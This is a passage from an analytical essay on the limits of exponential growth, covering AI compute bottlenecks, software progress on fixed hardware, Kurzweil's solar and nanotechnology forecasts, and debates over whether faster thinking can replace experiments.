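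AI chip sales could nevertheless grow quickly because AI started with a small share of the world's chip capacity. TSMC could give Nvidia wafers that might otherwise have gone into phones. Part of the higher spending also went to Nvidia's high margins rather than to more silicon. Neither source of growth can last indefinitely. Once AI uses most of the advanced capacity, its supply of silicon can grow only as fast as manufacturers add plants.

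So far, shortages have appeared mainly after the processor is finished. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor, and a demanding packaging step joins them. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, not processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in quantity. A gigabyte of it takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for laptops and phones.

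Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying users ran into limits and outages. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Whether these limits cap the growth of AI

According to course material from Stanford, computing needs chips, memory, energy and network links, so usable computing can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of these. In the course's illustrative figures, energy grows slowest, at 15% a year, which limits growth in usable computing to the same rate.

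AI computing has grown about ten times as fast as that. The formula is wrong because it treats AI as already using all available energy. AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's electricity use and on the order of 1% of the world's. A user that small can double its consumption without the total supply doubling, provided it outbids other users. A single AI company can likewise grow faster than the industry by outbidding its competitors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry as a whole, at least in 2025.

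Companies have eased several limits by spending more. Developers who could not get a grid connection bought turbines, and Broadcom doubled its output of computing power in three months. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel does not expect electricity supply to be a serious problem in the United States, because gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades can add 20 gigawatts a year. He expects processors and memory to be the limit by 2030. That seems plausible, because developers without a grid connection can use a worse and more expensive source of power, while chipmakers have no such substitute for a lithography machine.

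Money may run short. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. New Carlisle has cost less, about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. The Information concludes that capital, rather than computing, is becoming the main bottleneck, with nearly $7 trillion needed by 2030 on one projection of demand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic had paid for its expansion and judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both views could be right if investors can pay for the next few years but not for the whole decade. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow later that year, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

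The size of the economy sets a more distant limit. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If it kept growing 1.7-fold a year in an economy growing 2%, it would reach 10% of GDP in about four years and all of it in a little over eight. Long before then, growth in AI spending would have to slow to the economy's growth rate, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. Computing power would still grow as chips improved, but the growth that comes from construction would mostly end.

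### Software progress with fixed hardware

Better algorithms don't require new factories, so the intelligence explosion that Good imagined might begin with software improvements alone, on existing chips. The main objection is that AI research also requires experiments, which take computing power. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, and methods that help a small model often don't help a large one.

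A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let K be the computing available for experiments and L the amount of thinking that goes into research, both set to 1 today. If the two are strong complements, the speed of research might be

R = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

With K fixed at 1, a tenfold rise in L raises R to only 1.8, and an infinite rise brings it to 2. This ceiling disappears if thinking can substitute for experiments, by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula. The scarcer input eventually limits progress when the elasticity is below 1, while growth in either input is enough to sustain progress when it is above 1.

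Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which would let software keep advancing rapidly on fixed hardware. When they assumed that the most informative experiments have to grow along with the most advanced models, the estimate dropped to about zero, which would stop that progress almost at once. Ten years of data from four companies are too little to settle which estimate is right. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

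Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT found evidence in 2025 that part of what people call software progress in AI appeared only because hardware was growing too. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the MIT group tested important innovations from that period on small models, those innovations could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with the amount of computing used. An AI researcher might still be able to predict such advantages from theory or from a series of small tests.

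Evidence from 2026 points more towards software as the source of recent AI progress. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single index, and the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Over much of the same period, growth in chip sales slowed from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. The faster progress coincided with the rise of reasoning models, a software advance in which models learn to work through a problem in steps before answering. But hardware may also have contributed, because the chips from the 2023 surge took time to install and reasoning models use a great deal of computing both in training and in use.

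AI also does a growing share of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A month later, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that evaluators judged Anthropic's pace to have doubled. If research is going faster because of AI, L is rising steeply. But K has also been rising. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Agents and experiments also run on the same kinds of chips, so a company with fixed hardware can give more computing to one only by taking it from the other.

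No leading developer has stopped adding chips, so nobody has yet observed software progress with K held constant. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is China, where chips have been scarcer. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The computing used for the most advanced models has been growing fivefold a year, so a developer with a seventh as much would be about 15 months behind if hardware were all that mattered. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. National totals are only a rough guide to what any one developer can use, but the comparison suggests that good software can make up for a substantial part of a hardware shortage. However, developers who are behind catch up partly by learning from models that others have already trained on more chips,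 and a developer at the front can't do that.

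## Two physical technologies forecast to grow like computing: solar power and nanotechnology

Kurzweil's April 2008 column in The Christian Science Monitor provides a test of the conversion form, the claim that physical fields speed up because they turn into information technologies. He called nanotechnology one such field and predicted that solar power, made cheap by nanotechnology, could meet all of the world's energy needs within 20 years. The solar forecast comes due in 2028 and can be checked against good yearly data. Nanotechnology has no comparable record, so the case for it depends on physics and on what laboratories have built.

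### The solar forecast

Kurzweil reasoned that solar power was doubling every two years and at that rate would supply all the world's energy within 20 years. Ten doublings in 20 years is 1,024-fold growth, so his forecast implies that solar supplied about 0.1% of the world's energy in 2008. Its share would then reach 12.5% in 2022, 50% in 2026 and 100% in 2028.

He repeated the forecast at a trade show in 2016, with new figures but the same end date. Solar Power World reported that he told the audience solar had produced 0.5% of the world's energy in 2012 and now produced 2%, only six doublings short of 100%. This version is slightly more ambitious, since it implies 64% by 2026.

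Solar output grew fast, from 256 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). It doubled every 2.9 years on average. But 2,778 TWh is 10 exajoules, and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply at just over 600 exajoules. Solar therefore supplied about 1.7% of all energy in 2025, compared with the 35% that the 2008 forecast required.

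That comparison is a little unfair to solar because energy statistics count all the heat in coal, oil and gas. Evans and Nam (2026) point out in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that the world loses about two-thirds of its primary energy before that energy can move a car or warm a home. Solar panels deliver electricity, and people can use almost all of it. If only about 200 exajoules do useful work, solar's contribution is closer to 5%.

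| Year | 2008 forecast | 2016 version | Actual share of all energy | Rough share of useful energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 0.1% | – | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2015 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2022 | 12.5% | 16% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 35% | 45% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 2026 | 50% | 64% | about 2% | about 6% |

Estimates of actual solar output in 2026 cover the first half of the year, when solar panels generated 1,564 TWh. That was just over 10% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). But electricity is only about 22% of the energy that final users consume. Most of the rest is fuel for vehicles, furnaces and boilers, and solar can replace that fuel only after people have bought electric versions of those machines.

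### Where the forecast went wrong

Slower doubling explains little of the error in Kurzweil's solar forecast. The world had 16 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2008, according to PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?*, and about 2,974 GW by the end of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). Capacity therefore doubled about every 2.3 years, close to Kurzweil's figure of two years.

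Kurzweil's bigger mistake was the starting point. With the output of today's average panel, 16 GW of panels would produce about 17 TWh a year, or roughly 0.012% of the energy the world used in 2008. Solar was therefore 13 doublings away from 100%, not ten, and even at his pace would not have reached it until 2034. His forecast for 2025 was about 21 times too high, the product of a factor of 8 from the starting share, 2.2 from slower growth and 1.2 from rising demand for energy. His figure of 2% for 2016 was also about ten times too high, though it was much closer to solar's share of electricity, which was a little over 1%.

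Kurzweil still forecast solar's growth better than most official experts. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected the world to have 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030. Doubling every two years from 16 GW in 2008 gives 256 GW by 2016, and the world passed 244 GW that year. The agency went on underestimating solar for years, largely because it kept expecting yearly installations to level off.

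The economist Arnold Kling objected to Kurzweil's forecast on Econlib (2008) a month before the column appeared. Kling argued that the doubling would stop unless somebody found an efficient kind of solar power that could work on a large scale, and that if somebody did, solar should double faster than every two years. He thought it would take great luck to average one doubling every two years for twenty years.

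Kling was right to doubt that solar would keep growing at a steady rate, but growth slowed rather than stopping or taking off. Capacity doubled about every 1.9 years up to 2016 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. His guess that large-scale solar was 15 to 25 years away also looks accurate. Other guesses, which he admitted were only intuition, were less accurate. He expected wind power never to become economical, but new onshore wind farms now produce electricity for $33 per megawatt-hour (MWh), compared with $44 for solar, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported by Balkan Green Energy News (2026).

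Growth in yearly solar installations has slowed, from 93% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reported a forecast that installations would fall in 2026, for the first time since 2018. Another forecast, in pv Europe, is for an 8% fall, mainly because of policy changes in China. Solar output still rose 30% in 2025, its fastest growth in eight years.

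The IEA now expects the world to add 3,600 GW of solar capacity by 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That would bring the total to about 6,600 GW, which implies a doubling time of about five years. The agency's record suggests that this forecast may be too low. But even if solar output kept doubling every 2.9 years, as it did over the past decade, it would not match the amount of useful energy the world uses today until about 2038.

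### More panels and better panels

Kurzweil's comparison between solar and computing confuses growth in quantity with the rate of improvement. In an interview quoted in Big Think's *No Future Energy Crisis*, he said that a new iPhone was twice as good as one from two years earlier, for half the cost, and added, "That is happening with solar energy—it is doubling every two years." That doubling was in the amount of solar energy in the world. A panel bought two years later was cheaper and slightly more efficient, but it did not offer four times the value for money, as the new iPhone did.

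According to pv magazine, IRENA found that the cost of building a large solar plant fell 87% between 2010 and 2024, to $691 per kilowatt. A dollar bought 7.7 times as much capacity in 2024 as in 2010, a compound gain of 16% a year. That is very good for a physical technology and faster than the 9.5% a year that Magee's group measured for earlier decades, but the quantity installed grew faster still, by 36% a year from 2008 to 2025. Under Wright's law, that growth would explain much of the fall in cost.

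The sceptics of 2008 were wrong about the cost of solar power. One reader complained under Kling's post that solar cost about $11,000 per installed kilowatt and that the price was hardly falling. Kurzweil and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had studied solar together for the US National Academy of Engineering, expected it to become cheaper than coal and oil within five years. In most places it took longer, but they were right that solar would get cheaper. More than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

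### Cheap panels in an expensive system

A solar panel is a standard product that a factory can make by the million and ship anywhere. A solar power station also needs land, permits, frames, wiring, workers and a connection to the grid. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) separated improvements in hardware from those in "soft technology", such as the procedures for designing, approving and installing a system. Hardware improvements could spread between countries through trade, but soft technology improved more slowly and often did not spread to other places.

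A solar system now costs about 1% of what it did in 1980, and soft technology contributed only 10 to 15% of that fall, according to HKUST's *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition*. Better hardware also reduced some soft costs, such as installation labor, because crews install fewer panels for the same output when each panel produces more power. But hardware costs fell faster, so soft costs now often make up 35 to 64% of the total, Electronics For You reports. If soft costs are 35% of the total, free hardware would cut the cost of a plant by a factor of 2.9. If they are 64%, it would cut the cost by a factor of only 1.6. Panels that improved as fast as chips would exhaust that saving within a few years.

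Solar power does not always get cheaper when panels do. Module prices in China have fallen more than 60% since early 2023, but solar electricity in the United States rose from 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to 7.0 cents in 2024. PV Tech's *IRENA*, a summary of the agency's cost figures, attributes the increase to slow permits, delays in connecting to the grid and the cost of equipment other than panels. Tariffs also kept American buyers from getting the full benefit of the lower module prices. Some of the fall in module prices was not technical progress, since Chinese manufacturers have lost nearly $5 billion since early 2024.

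Kurzweil was right that capturing one ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth would meet the world's energy needs, but collecting it takes a lot of land. If a solar farm fits about 50 megawatts on each square kilometre, replacing the 200 exajoules of useful energy the world consumes each year would take roughly a million square kilometres, an area the size of Egypt. The planet has room for that, but someone has to buy or lease each site and build a power line to it.

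Solar output also does not match demand through the day. On an average day in the first half of 2026, solar met more than a quarter of the world's electricity demand between 11:00 and 14:00 and almost none between 20:00 and 05:00. In Chile, it met 71% of demand at midday and almost none by 21:00. New panels add most of their electricity when the grid may already have plenty, so their output becomes less valuable as more are installed. In some countries, midday prices already fall below zero or grid operators tell solar farms to switch off.

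Batteries are the best reason to think this problem is temporary. The average cost of installing them fell 95% between 2010 and 2025, from $2,634 to $140 per kilowatt-hour, so the capacity a dollar buys grew about 22% a year. Ember expects the batteries installed worldwide in 2026 to be able to move 34% of new daily solar output to hours without sun, up from 4% in 2021. According to Ember's *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed*, storage costs about $65 per MWh. If half the output of a solar farm goes through a battery, its electricity costs about $77 per MWh instead of $44. This storage covers the night but not a dark winter week, for which Ember still expects countries to need wind, hydropower, nuclear power or long-term storage.

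Solar power can spread very quickly where buyers do not have to wait for a power company to build anything. In Pakistan it went from 3% of electricity to 22% in four years, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Most of this growth came from households and businesses that put cheap imported panels on their own roofs. The country's weak grid now wastes part of what they generate.

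Solar's success does little to support the conversion form, because solar never became an information technology. Kurzweil expected nanoengineered panels and nanoengineered fuel cells to store their energy. Instead, almost all panels use crystalline silicon cells, which Bell Labs first demonstrated in 1954, and lithium-ion batteries provide most of the new storage. Modern cells contain some layers only nanometres thick, but much of the fall in cost came from huge factories, thinner wafers and many small gains in efficiency. Kurzweil predicted solar's growth fairly well, but for the wrong reason. The number of units of a modular physical product can grow for decades at close to the pace of Moore's law while the product itself improves at less than half that pace and the system around it improves more slowly still.

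### Machines that place atoms

Nanotechnology is a better candidate for conversion, at least in the form Kurzweil had in mind. The word now covers almost any work on structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), including particles in sunscreen. Kurzweil meant something far more ambitious, which the American engineer Eric Drexler outlined in a 1981 paper and made famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

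Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide at random until they react. Drexler proposed to control the collisions. A tiny mechanical arm would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. A program would then direct the arm to the next spot. *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book, describes arms, gears and bearings made of stiff, diamond-like carbon, working in a vacuum. Vast numbers of these machines would make small blocks in parallel, and larger machines would join the blocks into bigger ones until the product was large enough to see.

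The proposed speed of nanotechnology comes from the small size of its machines. At the same speed of movement, an arm a million times shorter can complete a million times as many strokes per second. Drexler calculated that a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram could make about a kilogram of product every hour. Such a factory could build a copy of itself in about an hour, so some forecasters treat it as the last stage of an industrial explosion.

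In such a factory, matter would behave much like software. The same machine could turn the same simple raw materials into a kettle or a computer by following different instructions, and making another copy would mean running the file again. Small errors would also disappear, as they do in digital circuits. An atom either bonds at the right site or does not, so a slight inaccuracy in the arm would not affect the product. Designers could then rely on standard parts identical down to the atom, which would give them something like the libraries that Whitney credited for the success of chip design.

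Even Drexler's factories would not remove the limits that Whitney found in machines that carry power, and each kilogram of product would still need a kilogram of raw material and the energy to rearrange it. But if the factories worked as he calculated, changing their instructions would be enough to improve most manufactured goods, which is very close to what premise 3 of the conversion form requires.

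### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's machines could never work. He first argued that even at a billion bonds a second, one machine would need about 19 million years to make 6 × 10²³ bonds, the number in perhaps 30 grams of product. The machines would therefore have to build enormous numbers of other machines. Drexler agreed that production needed vast numbers of devices, so this point did not refute his plan.

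Smalley's main objections were about chemistry. When a bond forms, it affects many atoms within about a nanometre. Smalley thought a machine would need a separate finger to control each of them, and that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would not all fit. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also warned of sticky fingers, meaning that an atom might bond to the arm that carried it and fail to release.

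Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the molecular machine in every living cell that links amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. It holds the right molecules next to each other so that they react, without gripping every atom. A mechanical tool could do the same, and it would release an atom if the workpiece bound that atom more strongly than the tool did.

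Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said they do it only in water, where biology has never made steel or a silicon crystal. He argued that a machine based on them would share their limits, while one that worked without water would need a new kind of chemistry. He accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". Drexler answered that he had always proposed dry, mechanical chemistry. He had cited the ribosome only to show that a molecular machine can follow instructions and build a precise product.

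The ribosome does show that, so Smalley's objection fails as a general law against programmable molecular machines. But the ribosome provides little evidence about whether stiff carbon arms would work in a vacuum. Some experiments provide more. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle that can sense single atoms, to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. In 2003 a group in Osaka used mechanical force alone to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back. In both experiments a single tip was enough, and it released the atom or molecule it was placing.

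A weaker form of Smalley's point still holds. Both groups worked with a carefully chosen reaction on a very cold surface. For every kind of bond in a product, researchers would have to find a tool that picks up the right atom, releases it in the right place and disturbs nothing else. Drexler never claimed that a program could force any atom into any position, but a general-purpose factory would need many reliable reactions.

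### Heat, surfaces and friction

The British physicist Richard Jones made a different case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and in *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 issue on the Singularity. He accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, because cells are full of them, but he thinks Drexler's designs copy ordinary engineering at a scale where heat, surfaces and friction behave very differently.

At room temperature, every atom and every small part shakes constantly. If a spring of stiffness k_s holds the tip of an arm in place, the typical size of its random movement in one direction is

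σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, k_B T is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a tip held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. At 0.1 newtons per metre, which is closer to the stiffness of a flexible protein, the tip moves by 0.2 nanometres and would often miss its target.

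Drexler therefore has a good answer to thermal motion if his machines are stiff enough. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays by more than 0.1 nanometres. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this happens about once in a million attempts, and with 20, only a few times in a trillion. But the whole arm has to be this stiff, including its joints and motor. Jones doubted that a complete machine, with moving parts that need some clearance between them, could keep to such tolerances.

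Surfaces also matter more in small objects. In a cube with 1,000 atoms along each edge, 0.6% of the atoms are on the surface, compared with 49% in a cube with ten along each edge. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with, so they tend to rearrange themselves or stick to whatever they touch. In simulations of tiny diamond particles, the outer layers have curled into a form more like graphite. Attaching hydrogen atoms to the surface, as Drexler's designs do, can prevent this, but Jones wanted evidence that each proposed part would keep its shape.

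A kilogram of diamond cut into cubes 10 nanometres wide would have a surface area of about 170,000 square metres, more than 20 football pitches. Even slight friction over such an area could produce a lot of heat. Drexler expected friction to be very low, because two hard surfaces whose atoms don't line up can slide past each other almost freely. Experiments with graphite have since confirmed this effect, though they tested pairs of clean sheets, which are much simpler than a box of gears and motors running at high speed.

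Jones also asked how raw materials would get into the factory. The inside has to stay almost perfectly clean, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen can react with a tool, but it also needs a constant supply of other molecules from the dirty world outside. Cells avoid this problem by working in water and tolerating some contamination. Their machines are soft, find their partners through random motion and fold into shape on their own. Jones recommended copying this approach, but it gives up much of what made Drexler's plan attractive, because soft machines cannot easily make hard materials and their behaviour is much harder to calculate in advance.

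At Congress's request, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, assessed the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Their committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions Drexler's factories would manage, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how efficiently they would use energy. It did not declare the factories impossible, and it recommended supporting researchers who could connect the theory to experiments.

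That conclusion is a problem for Kurzweil's claim that nanotechnology doubles in capability about every year. An exponential forecast needs a starting value as well as a growth rate, and a factory that nobody has built has no output to start from. Solar power shows how badly a wrong starting value can distort such a forecast.

### What laboratories can build

DNA nanotechnology has come closest to letting people make an object from a computer file. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology folded a long strand of viral DNA into squares, stars and smiling faces about 100 nanometres across, using roughly 200 short strands to hold it in place. A designer now draws a shape, software works out the sequences, and a company makes the strands, which assemble themselves when mixed, heated and cooled. Researchers have since used DNA to build a rotating motor and an arm that electric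 fields can swing.

These structures have the weaknesses expected of Jones's soft machines. They are flexible, usually need salty water and position things only to within a few nanometres, which is too coarse to place single atoms. They are also expensive. In 2017 a group in Munich that used bacteria to produce the DNA expected a cost of around €200 a gram, hundreds of thousands of times the price of steel.

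Microscope tips can place single atoms far more precisely, but very slowly. IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. In 2016 a group at Delft University of Technology stored about 8,000 bits by moving individual chlorine atoms, taking roughly ten minutes to write each 64-bit block. At one atom per second, assembling a gram of carbon would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe, so even thousands of tips working in parallel would be far too slow.

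The most advanced use of this technique is in computing. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a quantum processor with 11 qubits, the basic units of quantum information, built around phosphorus atoms that it had positioned in silicon with a microscope tip. A handful of precisely placed atoms can be valuable if they process information, but they are useless as a bridge or a battery. Today's slow methods are therefore useful first in computing, the field that was already improving fastest.

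AI has made the most difference to protein design, which Drexler's 1981 paper proposed as a first step towards more general molecular machines. For decades the main obstacle was predicting how a chain of amino acids would fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this for natural proteins, and other AI systems now generate sequences intended to produce a desired shape or function. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed from scratch, the best of which worked about as efficiently as a typical natural enzyme, though on an easy test molecule. The same year, Chai Discovery found antibodies that bound to half of its 52 targets, testing at most 20 designs per target. Older methods often required screening millions of candidates.

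In protein design, the second premise of the conversion form is therefore coming true, since people increasingly describe and control proteins as data. The third premise, that everything the field delivers will then improve as fast as computing, has much less support. Software can produce a thousand designs in an afternoon, but a laboratory needs days or weeks to make the proteins and test them. Manufacturing a tonne of the best one requires fermentation tanks, sugar, purification equipment and electricity, and faster design doesn't make any of these cheaper.

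Drexler's factory would overcome this by making production, like design, a matter of instructions. Kurzweil expected such devices in the 2020s, but by late 2026 nobody had demonstrated one. No known law of physics rules the factory out, and better AI could help by searching for reactions, testing designs in simulation and controlling microscope tips. But until somebody builds a machine that places atoms quickly, in large numbers and with few errors, there is no rate of improvement to measure or project forward.

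## Whether better thinking can replace experiments

The research form, in which machine intelligence does the research that physical technology needs, rests on the premise that the speed of thinking is what limits progress. Whether that is true depends on how much physical testing better thinking can replace.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly attacked the premise in 2008, in The Technium's *Thinkism*. He expects machines to become smarter than people, quite possibly before 2045, but he thinks believers in an instant Singularity confuse intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. His argument has three premises:

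1. Existing data do not contain all the knowledge that hard problems require.
2. The missing data have to come from experiments, which take physical time.
3. Simulations do not remove the delay, because researchers have to check them against the real thing, at the real thing's pace.
4. Therefore intelligence alone cannot set the pace of progress.

Kelly's main example for the first premise is ageing. He doubts that any intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the published research. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

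Kelly quotes and disputes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to several laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. AlphaFold's success with natural proteins has since shown that existing data held more information than many biologists had expected. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and it has not led to the nanomachine in the scenario.

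The second premise is true, but the delay varies enormously. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, while a study of human ageing can take decades.

The third premise is the least secure. A reader of the newsletter edition, Kelly's *Thinkism*, objected that scientists already experiment on digital copies of the things they study, and that such experiments are a kind of thinking. Kelly answers that somebody must first check that the copy is accurate. Often, though, researchers can do this with old records. They can compare a model of a drug's ten-year effects with the histories of patients who took it ten years ago and, if the model matches, run it millions of times. They still have to wait for results when they study something nobody has tried, such as a drug that acts on a new target.

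Kelly's argument therefore shows that progress has a speed limit, but not what the limit is. He grants that AI will speed up science and hopes the effect will be significant. His premises don't rule out a tenfold acceleration.

### Fewer experiments, or more at once

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments and disputes how many it needs and how long they must take. A small formula shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a project takes n rounds, one after another, and each round consists of a time h for thinking and a time e for testing. The total time is

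T = n(h + e)

Faster thinking reduces the time spent thinking in each round of research, but Kelly argues that the experiment itself takes some minimum time. His critic replies that a better thinker needs fewer rounds and can also build instruments that shorten each experiment.

The evidence that better thinking could reduce the number of rounds of experiments is mostly historical. The Greeks built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator with about 30 gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity for 1,400 years. Ancient civilizations apparently had the materials for hot-air balloons, but none flew until 1783. These cases suggest that people can overlook an invention for centuries when its parts already exist. We can't tell from them how common such oversights are, because anyone compiling the list would leave out the problems that did need new data. Materials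 may also explain some of the delay in inventing the balloon, which needs a lot of light, nearly airtight cloth that was expensive before mechanical weaving.

Half the people in one study recognized Napoleon in a portrait reduced to 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is a second piece of evidence that a good thinker can get a great deal out of very little data, but it seems limited. Those people had already seen Napoleon and many thousands of other faces, so the 168 bits were enough only to pick out someone they already knew.

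The case for parallel experiments is better. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Testing a million compounds would take 652 rounds, or almost two years at one round a day. If a chemist or an AI could first rule out all but 1,536 of them, a single day would be enough, so the gains from thinking and automation multiply here.

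The same method works badly on patients. If a round were a year-long trial, testing even a perfect shortlist would take a year and, at 300 patients per compound, about 460,000 volunteers.

Kelly's critic also cites the Second World War as six years that brought radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation ran three or four times as fast as before. But Britain already had a chain of radar stations when the war began, and a German jet had flown days earlier. The Manhattan Project gathered brilliant physicists, but it spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. The war is as much an example of governments buying more physical equipment as of better thinking.

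The critic suggests that a smarter mind might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one learns from a thousand. That may be true, but nobody has measured the ratio, and the critic concedes that models will still need physical checks.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biophysicist, looks for a position between those of Kelly and Kelly's critic. He starts from an idea in economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. Similarly, the marginal return to intelligence, the extra progress that a little more intelligence brings, depends on what else is scarce.

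Dario Amodei lists five things that may limit how much greater intelligence speeds up progress. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another. Data may be missing. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people do now. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow the work down, and physical laws set limits that no one can get around. He adds that intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing cell tests that replace animal tests.

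Amodei then imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, for much the same reasons as Kelly. But he estimates that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

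Amodei bases the tenfold figure on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. He concludes that talent limits their rate, and that AI could raise it at least tenfold. He is very sceptical of a hundredfold gain, because a century of progress in one year would require too many experiments to work the first time.

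Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. He writes that biologists had known of this bacterial defence system since the 1980s and took 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 they had found only a set of repeated DNA sequences with no known purpose. In the early 2000s Francisco Mojica searched databases and noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. He proposed that they were part of an immune system. This idea came from thinking about existing data, but other researchers then had to test it in live bacteria, which confirmed it in 2007, and work out the chemistry before anyone could use the system to edit a gene. Better thinking would have shortened the 25 years, but by less than Amodei implies.

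His forecast for cancer also goes further than his own premises. He says death rates have fallen about 2% a year, so medicine is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, 50 years would cut the death rate by 64% and 100 years by 87%. The reduction of 95% or more that he thinks possible would take at least 148 years.

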